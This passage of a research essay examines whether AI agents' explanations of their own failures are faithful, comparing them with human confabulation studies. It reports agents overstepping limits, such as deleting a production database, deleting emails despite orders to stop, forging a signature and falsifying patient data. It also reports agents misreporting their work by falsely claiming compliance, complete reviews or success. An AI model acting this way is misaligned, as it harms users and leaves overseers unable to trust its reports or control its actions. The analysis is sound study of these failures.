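Hadley and MacKay (2006) found that this advantage depended on contrast. People remembered taboo words better than neutral ones when the two were mixed in a rapidly flashed list, but they remembered all-taboo lists no better than all-neutral ones. Similarly, Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitalizing a word made a small model name it far more often only when the surrounding words were in lower case.

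In people, taboo words also cause bodily arousal, such as sweating, which many researchers think contributes to the memory effect. A model has no body, so any similar effect would have to come from patterns in its training text. A person who reads a list of words forgets most of them, but a rule in an agent's context stays there word for word, so the agent doesn't need the swear word to help it remember.

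An agent comes closest to forgetting when the software replaces part of a long session with a summary. If emphasis works on models as it does on people, an instruction the user typed in capitals or with swearing should appear in the summary more often than the same instruction in plain words. If contrast matters, an agent should quote a profane rule more often when the rest of the file is polite than when every rule contains swearing. Neither prediction appears to have been tested.

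### People's reasons for their own behaviour

Echolalia, priming and memory may help explain why an agent repeats a rule's words. They are less useful for explaining why it would offer the rule as a reason, which is better compared to how people explain their own behavior.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behaviour because they had arranged it. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a recording they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm during the snake pictures. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change.

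In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had already held their new opinion.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, from their own study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

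Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did. Their reports will be accurate when the real cause is salient and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. Shoppers can readily see why good material would affect their choice, but not why an item's position on the right would.

This account predicts that an onlooker would often give the same reasons as the person who acted. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) tested this by asking people to judge a job applicant and say how details in her file had affected their judgements. For most judgements, their reports were closer to the guesses of people who hadn't read the file than to the effects the researchers measured. The test for privileged access in models works much the same way, with a second model as the onlooker.

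Critics soon disputed this evidence. A reanalysis of the Bellows study with different statistics found that people did have some access to what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants' answers could have reflected what they thought the experimenters wanted. It also reasonably objects to using agreement with onlookers as evidence, since a person and an onlooker may agree because both are right.

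*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection, which observes that process, with later reasoning about it. A shopper could accurately report comparing the fabrics and still not know that the stockings' position had swayed the choice. This weakens the claim that people have no insight into their own thinking, but it does less to show that their explanations are reliable, because people who ask "why?" usually want the causes.

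The agents' explanations fit Nisbett and Wilson's account in that they are fluent and plausible, and most could have come from someone who had only read the transcript. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws the same parallel and suggests that models can produce plausible explanations unconnected to the real causes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how six models explained their errors.

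People form theories about human behaviour partly by living among other people and observing themselves, whereas a model learns mainly from text, and the mistakes described in that text are mostly human ones. An agent may therefore explain its failures with causes that would fit a person. The Replit agent said it had "panicked", and Claude told Baude that it had been careless. If this is right, agents should often blame haste, carelessness or guessing, and seldom mention causes specific to models, such as the position of an instruction in the context or an unlucky choice of token.

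Some differences also favour the model. An agent often has an exact record of the commands it ran, while a person has to rely on memory. Researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed, but a shopper who has already chosen a pair of stockings cannot make that first choice again.

### Split-brain patients

Some striking false explanations come from people whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right. He pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

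The split-brain patient was confabulating, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. He could see his action but lacked the information that led to it, so he explained it using the information he had. An agent could be in a similar position if the product has removed the thinking that led to a command. If the parallel holds, agents should invent more reasons when this thinking is missing than when it is still in the context. But split-brain patients have lost a connection that most people have, and it is unclear whether models have a comparable one.

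### Crediting what stands out

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify a cause correctly if it was salient and plausible, but salience can also mislead. Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske (1975) had observers sit around two people and listen to the same scripted conversation. Observers who faced one speaker thought that speaker had influenced the conversation more. Observers who could see both equally well rated the two speakers' influence about the same.

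*Illusory causation* (2002) states that people have a robust tendency to give salient causes too much credit. The four studies it reports suggest that people take in salient information differently from the start, so the bias doesn't arise only when they later decide what to blame.

The parallel with agents needs care because an agent that quotes a rule against guessing isn't saying that the rule caused the failure. It may instead be using the rule's wording to name its mistake. The PocketOS agent blamed guessing and never mentioned the borrowed token, but the rule's salience may not be the reason, since guessing was also a fair description of what the agent had done.

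Taylor and Fiske's observers were also judging other people, and the person they could see best stood out to them. In an agent's context, text stands out because of capitals, wording or position. Capitals had a comparable effect on what Dillitzer and colleagues' small model reported, though it was reporting what it was focusing on, not the cause of a failure.

If salience biases agents as it does people, changing which rule is emphatic should change the reason an agent gives. Suppose an agent has deleted a database using a borrowed credential, and its rule file contains one rule against guessing and another against borrowing credentials. If the record of the deletion stays the same, the agent should be more likely to say that it guessed when only the first rule is in capitals, and more likely to blame the credential when only the second is. If its answers don't change, relevance is the better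 explanation.

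## Does quoting a broken rule explain why it was broken?

An agent can quote the most relevant rule exactly and correctly admit to breaking it, yet the user may still not know why it did so. Similarly, a driver doing 50 in a 30 zone can truthfully say "I broke the speed limit" whether they missed the sign, saw it but were late for work, thought the limit applied only in school hours, or forgot it after an hour on the road.

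"I guessed" is more informative because it describes something the agent did. If the PocketOS agent had checked what the volume contained, it probably wouldn't have deleted the volume, so guessing helped cause the deletion. But the rule against guessing doesn't explain why the agent guessed at that step, when agents routinely look things up. If the rule was in a rule file, it was probably in the context throughout the session, including the steps where the agent behaved well, so something else must have led the agent to guess.

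### Different histories, same quotation

At least five histories could lead an agent to quote the same rule after a failure, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What happened before the action | What a developer might change |
|---|---|
| The rule was in the context but had no influence on the agent's choice | Repeat the rule near the action, or have software block the action |
| The agent took account of the rule and overrode it | Tell the agent that it may stop with the task unfinished |
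| The agent judged that the rule did not cover the action | Widen the rule or explain its purpose |
| The agent accepted the rule but was wrong about the facts | Give the agent clearer information, such as which environment a volume belongs to |
| The software dropped the rule when it shortened the context | Store the rule outside the conversation and resend it |

An agent's quotation of a broken rule helps show why the agent broke it only if agents are more likely to quote the rule after some causes of failure than after others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents quote the rule in 80% of the cases where they overrode it and in 80% of the cases where it had no influence on them. The quotation then doesn't make either explanation more likely relative to the other.

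In practice, some causes probably make a quotation somewhat more likely than others. An agent that had judged a rule inapplicable might defend its judgement when challenged, although Alnasser and colleagues found that models often apologise for correct answers, which suggests that many would give way. An exact quotation is also evidence that the rule had not dropped out of the agent's context, because a model cannot copy text that is no longer there, but the user may have put the rule back.

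### When the software drops the rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an executive at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted emails while she typed orders to stop. The agent may have lost her original instruction by then. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she writes that this happened when her large inbox triggered compaction (the summarising of older context).

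Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered that she had told it not to act without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have given this answer even if the instruction had been missing from its context during the deletions. The reply therefore doesn't show that the agent knowingly disobeyed her, even though it sounds like an admission.

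Her diagnosis is also incomplete. A screenshot shows the agent continuing after several orders to stop, and the loss of an earlier instruction cannot explain why it didn't obey them. The orders may have reached the model only after it had finished a batch of commands, but the screenshot doesn't show whether this happened.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar task 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing.

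When the researchers restated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the violations, but in 13 sessions the agent deleted emails with the restated instruction in its context. "I remember, and I violated it" would accurately describe those 13 sessions but would be misleading in a session where the instruction had disappeared.

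Compaction tends to remove rules about what an agent should leave alone, which are the kind that matter after a deletion. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 user instructions from real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 36.8% of these prohibitions, but only 6.2% of requirements for the product the agent was building. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that an agent can usually recover the requirements from its own files anyway.

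In a separate test with three rules against cheating, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6, the PocketOS model, left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the cheating began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain how it started. Salle and colleagues note that breaking the rules could instead cause the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary.

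A rule can also lose influence while it remains in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion by compaction from a slower decline, in which a prohibition gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. An agent could overlook the rule while working and still quote it perfectly later, because the user's complaint directs the agent's attention back to it.

### Breaking a rule after writing it down

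The best evidence on agents that know the rule comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 97 workplace scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each, a user hands over a routine task and leaves, and the agent can complete it only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, with nobody available to provide the other.

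The researchers placed the same rule either in an internal document that the agent had to consult or in the user's request. They also ran each task with and without persistence. With persistence, the software instructed the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. A program then checked whether the agent had changed what the rule protected. Across the study, 12 open models completed 13,968 runs, including control runs with no rule.

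| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

These averages combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke the document rule in 50% to 66% of runs, while the other six broke it in 0.5% to 6.2%.

Agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used any work tool. That doesn't prove the rule influenced the agent, but the agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of the transcripts, and it found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 violations of document rules (89%).

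The sample also includes the reasons agents gave in 178 violations with persistence, including some where the user had stated the rule. In 83% of them, the agent cited the user's goal, and in 42% it cited the opening instruction to finish. In 30% it argued that an exception applied, and in 20% it assumed that the tool would block anything improper. In 37 of the 178 runs, it broke the rule by mistake or while running what it took to be a test. A later admission of breaking the rule would be true in all of these cases, so it would not distinguish between them.

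The agents wrote these reasons before acting, which makes them better evidence than an explanation produced after a complaint. They could still be justifications for a choice that had other causes. The comparisons between conditions avoid this problem because the researchers changed one part of the situation and observed the effect. Persistence raised violations of document rules by 11.4 percentage points. When the software interrupted an agent's stop with a notice but no instruction to continue, violations differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only 1 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to continue therefore seems to have caused most of the increase, rather than the extra turn.

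The position of the rule mattered even more. Without persistence, agents broke document rules 27.5 points more often than the same rules stated by the user. Yet Lee and colleagues don't list the rule coming only from a document among the agents' reasons, although they grouped the reasons in a quarter of the runs as "other". Similarly, shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study never mentioned the position of the stockings, which had influenced their choice. If agents gave the user's words more weight than the document's, those that cited the user's goal may have come close to the real cause, but quoting the broken rule would leave that cause out.

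It can be harder to find a cause by changing the context when several causes support the same action. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) found that removing one of several redundant messages often didn't stop the violation.

Agents can also break a rule they know when they face obstacles and urgency. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes agents that rarely defied a rule at once. They moved towards breaking it after repeated obstacles, and along the way they reworded a firm constraint as a negotiable guideline. Without cues of urgency, agents in the same deadlock refused. If such an agent later quotes the rule in its original wording, the quotation leaves out the softer version the agent was working from when it acted.

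*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to choose between cheap suppliers and more expensive ones that met an environmental regulation. Compliance in the basic conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. No model complied in more than 9% of trials when the system prompt described the regulation without commanding obedience, enforcement was weak, and the user was in a hurry. The assistants had usually noticed the regulation, since they mentioned it in 96.0% of the study's 6,743 violations. In some of the other 4.0%, the rule may have had no influence, but an assistant could also have considered it without mentioning it.

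Some agents avoid an open conflict with a rule by reinterpreting the facts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data-entry errors, and overwrote them with values that met the limit. "I enrolled ineligible patients" would correctly report the violation, but an explanation of its cause would have to include the recruitment target and the convenient assumption about errors.

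Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own violations unethical when they reviewed the record afterwards. This suggests that the models could recognise the wrongdoing, but it doesn't show whether they did so while acting or, if they did, what outweighed the rule.

All these experiments put a rule in conflict with a goal, so they produce many cases of agents knowingly overriding the rule. Real failures may include a larger share of plain mistakes. Lee and colleagues also tested only open models, which differed widely, so it is risky to apply the averages to any particular agent.

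### What agents disclosed without being asked

In the published incidents, agents confessed after users complained. In Unfinished-Bench, agents wrote a final report when they finished, without having been accused of anything, and these reports were much less contrite. In total across the 12 models, agents falsely claimed to have complied in 60 of the 178 judged reports (34%). In another 49 they described the action without calling it a violation, and in 2 they left it out. They disclosed the violation in only 67 reports, and in 43 of those they also justified it.

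The models that broke rules most often tended to disclose it least. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of its 20 judged runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10 runs.

One run shows how much a report can omit. Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a second signature. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and when the tool rejected this, it stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. The software reminded it to keep working. After the second reminder, the agent noted that the emergency payment option was only for resending payments that a bank had returned, then used it anyway. In its final report, the agent wrote that it had followed the documentation.

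If the user had complained, the agent might well have quoted the two-signature rule and apologised. That would have corrected the false report, but the user could still have overlooked the two reminders to continue. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six reminders.

### Causes missing from the PocketOS answer

Crane writes that the PocketOS agent explained "exactly which safety rules it ignored". The word "ignored" suggests that the agent knew the rules applied and acted against them, but its answer is also consistent with other explanations of what happened.

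The git rule applied to the deletion only by analogy. While working, the agent may never have connected the two, or it may have decided that the rule did not apply. The analogy would have been much easier to see once the database was gone and Crane was asking about it. A rule covering all destructive actions might have worked better than a more forceful git rule.

The agent may instead have accepted the rule against guessing but mistaken its belief about staging for a fact. If so, a clear label showing that the volume held production data might have prevented the deletion.

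The agent may instead have overridden the rules to get its task done. In Unfinished-Bench, agents most commonly committed a violation by using an emergency option after the normal path was blocked, which happened in 52 of the 178 judged runs. The PocketOS agent also looked for a way around an obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that agents' prompts commonly include an instruction to continue until the task is complete, and Cursor's prompt may have included one. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, committed no intentional violations in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, which is weak evidence against a deliberate override.

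A full account of why the agent guessed would not explain why the guess did so much damage. Without the borrowed token, the agent could not have deleted anything. Railway's system then deleted the volume immediately, although Abdelwahab writes that users who did the same thing from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added that delay to the route the agent used. Had the delay been in place, Crane could have restored the volume himself, even if the agent had made the same guess and broken the same rules.

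The agent probably had no information about the dashboard's delay, so its failure to mention the delay is easier to understand than its failure to mention the token.

Crane's proposals mostly address causes the agent didn't mention. He calls for confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored elsewhere and published commitments on recovery. His fifth proposal is that system prompts must not be the only layer of safety. He could have worked out most of this list from the command and Railway's documentation, without asking the agent why it had deleted the volume.

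## How accurate are models' accounts of their own behaviour?

Nobody knows the true cause of the PocketOS deletion, so nobody can check the agent's explanation against it. Researchers who measure whether explanations are faithful (whether they name the factors that produced the behaviour) therefore create a cause themselves, or change a model's input and see what difference that makes.

### Planting a cause

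In the standard test, a researcher adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The researcher then compares the model's answers with and without the cue. If the cue changed the answer and the model doesn't mention it when giving its reasons, the explanation is unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that models' step-by-step reasoning could leave out the cue that had swayed them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues reported similar omissions in reasoning models. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method, and for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think it was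 81.0% with one method and 71.9% with another.

These figures describe reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A user who asks an agent "why did you do that?" gets an explanation written afterwards, and *Would this change your answer?* includes a test of such explanations. Two Qwen models, with their thinking switched off, answered questions that contained a cue. In one set, the user gave an opinion on whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and the model then judged the same thing. The other set consisted of multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. The researchers then asked each model why it had given its answer. They also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it why the model had answered that way.

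For each model, each set contained 150 answers that the cue had changed and 150 that agreed with the cue but would have been much the same without it. A perfect explainer would name the cue as a cause for every answer in the first group and none in the second.

| Answers from | Explained by | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed the opinion when it didn't | Blamed the hint when it mattered | Blamed the hint when it didn't |
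|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

The Qwen models rarely named the cue that had influenced them. Opus named it far more often, but also cited cues that had made no difference. On the online posts, it cited the user's opinion every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A model that always cites the most conspicuous thing in its context will seem to understand its own behaviour whenever that thing happens to be the cause.

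The wording of the question mattered too. When asked whether its answer would change without the cue, Qwen3-8B answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the cue had made a difference. The same model had almost never mentioned the cue in response to an open question. The larger Qwen model nearly always answered no. If agents behave like the smaller model, a user who asks "Did you do this because you ignored my rule?" could get a yes that has little to do with the cause.

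### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A planted cue tests only whether a model reports one known factor. Simulatability is a broader test of whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. It has produced the most favourable recent evidence about self-explanations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, including medical records, employee profiles and moral dilemmas about cars. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model, the predictor, then predicted the first model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. For example, if the explanation gave the patient's age as the decisive factor, the predictor should predict a different answer for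 a much younger patient.

The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, its error rate falls from 20% to 15%. The gain is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, which is the share of errors the explanations removed, net of any new ones they caused.

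Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They fixed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the result also holds for large, recent systems.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and the men died again, so the principle it cited had not determined its choice.

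Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They attribute this partly to privileged access. That contrasts with the training experiment described earlier, in which two small models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. But privileged access could give a model information about how it generally weighs age against blood pressure without giving it a record of how it made one particular decision. That information would help predict its decisions about similar patients, but it would be less useful to somebody who wants to know why an agent deleted a database on one occasion.

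Explanations written after the answer seem less informative than reasoning written before it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three older models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Post-hoc explanations raised the share of answers that a predictor got exactly right by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 18.4 to 24.0 points for step-by-step reasoning.

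Part of that advantage came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own. In another version, the researchers measured which sentence of the passage had most influenced the answer and told the predictor. This improved predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, several times as much as the model's own account did. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the measured evidence in more fluent prose, the benefit was only about 2 points.

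### Explanations of ordinary mistakes

The models in Mayne and colleagues' study made routine judgements about tidy records. The main experiments in *Would this change your answer?* start with behaviour that looks odd, which is closer to what people ask agents about. The researchers took prompts mostly from real conversations and sampled 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out something unexpected in the responses and ran 5 to 15 counterfactual tests, changing part of the prompt each time to see whether the behaviour changed.

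In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) while explaining a short program. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". Removing the rest of the program did not help, and the error remained in about 73% of responses even with a comment explaining what the parameters did. The parameter names had caused the error, so if Gemma had apologised for careless arithmetic, the apology might have sounded right but would not have helped a developer discover that renaming the parameters would fix the problem.

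In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The investigation traced this to a forceful instruction in the system prompt to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A list of the rules the model had broken would have omitted the instruction that caused the failure, because the model had obeyed it.

A model can also give a plausible reason for a choice that depended on something else. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were similarly mistaken about why they chose their stockings.

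The researchers then tested whether the Qwen models' own explanations helped a predictor judge which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the accuracy of any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The transcript was more useful. In a similar test on Gemma's behaviour, Opus 4.8 was right about 73% to 74% of the time from the transcript alone, compared with about 50% for guessing.

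The two studies used very different behaviour, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. In their study, a model judging heart disease from nine listed features has few possible reasons to choose from, and the obvious ones are often right. The other study deliberately picked surprising behaviour, where the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. It also tested fewer models. People usually ask an agent "why?" after something surprising, so the negative result is probably the better guide to cases like PocketOS. It is still an imperfect guide, because only about 9% of the prompts came from agent transcripts and the models had their thinking switched off.

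### More convincing, less faithful

A researcher can ask a model to edit the input so that its own answer would change, instead of asking it for reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model might classify a film review as positive, then change as little of it as possible to make it negative. The researchers gave the edited review back to the same model. If the model still classified the review as positive, it had been wrong about what would change its answer.

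One study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the models' success rate at changing their own answers.

In one version, the model first wrote down the main reasons for its answer and then edited the corresponding parts of the text. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's answer. The explanations therefore looked better to a person but were less faithful. Something similar could happen when a user asks an agent to list the rules it broke and then explain the failure. The list would give the explanation a sensible structure, but that structure would come from the user's request.

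An edit that changes a model's answer doesn't necessarily show what produced the original answer. For example, replacing "dull" with "superb" might change a model's answer about a review even if the original answer depended mainly on the director's name.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise broader objections to tests that alter the input. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Models are also sensitive to trivial differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, so an edit may change the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Removing text can make a prompt unnatural, or leave the model to answer from what it learned in training. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

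These objections weaken some results more than others. *Would this change your answer?* dealt with chance by sampling many responses, and counted a change as real only if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Its main results also exclude edits that changed several things at once. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of artificial edits, but collected only one answer per case. Random variation would make those answers harder to predict with or without the explanation, so it can't easily account for the improvement. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention simulatability only in a footnote and don't examine such tests separately.

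They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument that a person can assess, but add that acting on an unfaithful one is unsafe. A developer could reasonably take "I guessed" as a suggestion to look for unchecked assumptions in the transcript.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent should be able to report what it did more accurately than why it did it, because its context usually contains a record of the commands it ran. Researchers can check its report against the same record.

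*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fitted within each model's context, and the researchers prompted the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

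Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and in about a fifth it admitted the gap. The tasks were feasible, and nobody had pressured the agents to hide anything.

Models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 had 61 incomplete runs. It admitted that 25 were incomplete and falsely described the other 36 as complete. Grok-4.6 had 82 incomplete runs. It made a false claim in only 8 but did not mention that the work was incomplete in 54. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and the false claims concealed failures to find them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

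False reports are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' records. In 162 of them (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

The researchers separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. The tests and the upload were real, so a user who saw only those would have had little reason to doubt the report.

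Only 25 of the 339 claims (7.4%) gave an unsupported cause for a technical problem, but this doesn't show that agents' causal explanations are usually right, because users notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong diagnosis and many reports don't discuss causes at all. In one of the 25 cases, an earlier assessment had suggested that one component might be the reason an application played no sound, and the agent stated this as fact in its final report. A later change fixed the problem by bypassing several components, so it didn't show which of them had been at fault. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for the agent's explanation of the problem.

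The disputed claims came from a larger collection by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent gave inaccurate reports in 22.6% of these episodes. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes became less frequent overall.

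In 27.6% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. It reported that it had met the developer's condition when the conversation showed that it had not. An agent can therefore cite the same rule twice, first to claim that it complied and later to apologise for breaking it.

Tang and colleagues could see how a problem was resolved in fewer than a tenth of the episodes. In those cases, the agent fixed the problem after an objection 91.5% of the time and without an objection 3.0% of the time. The researchers counted only problems that developers had objected to, so their figures miss false reports that nobody noticed and mistakes that agents corrected before anybody complained.

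Some agents go further and invent evidence of success. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by seven models from 2025. Agents fabricated success in 26% of them. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it usually followed the failure instead of causing it.

The same study shows why failures are hard to diagnose from their visible symptoms. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder silently failed at step 2, so the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23. An agent asked about the failure at that point would have a prominent error message in its context, while the output from step 2 would look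 unremarkable. Agents often got such diagnoses wrong while still working. In 24% of the failed runs, once recovery was no longer possible, they spent most of the remaining time repairing the wrong problem.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the most common decisive error, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. An agent that said "I guessed" after every failure would therefore have been right about three times in ten, without knowing anything about the particular case. The PocketOS agent may well have been right that it guessed, but guessing is such a common reason for failure that a correct answer is only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

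### Claiming success, then admitting fault

In every case that Yang and colleagues used to classify false claims, an agent made a confident claim about its work, the user challenged it, and the agent conceded in the same conversation. The claim and the concession were sometimes only one message apart.

Agents change their accounts after a user complains partly because the complaint contains new information. In one case, an agent repaired the code that sets up a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its work only after this, and correctly admitted that its code was discarding every instruction to create a table. It had good reason to change its account, but it had been wrong to claim a result earlier without checking it.

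Training may also encourage both habits. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and answers that announce completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that when language models judge whether an agent has finished a task, they tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that it has. In one set of tasks, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. A model trained with such judges could be rewarded for a confident report whether or not it had done the work.

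Once a user complains, the agreeable reply is an apology rather than a confident report, and models have many examples of apologies to imitate. A single tendency to say what seems to suit the reader could make a model too confident before a complaint and too apologetic after it. This explanation fits the evidence, but these studies of agents' reports can't confirm it because they observed the behaviour without varying the training.

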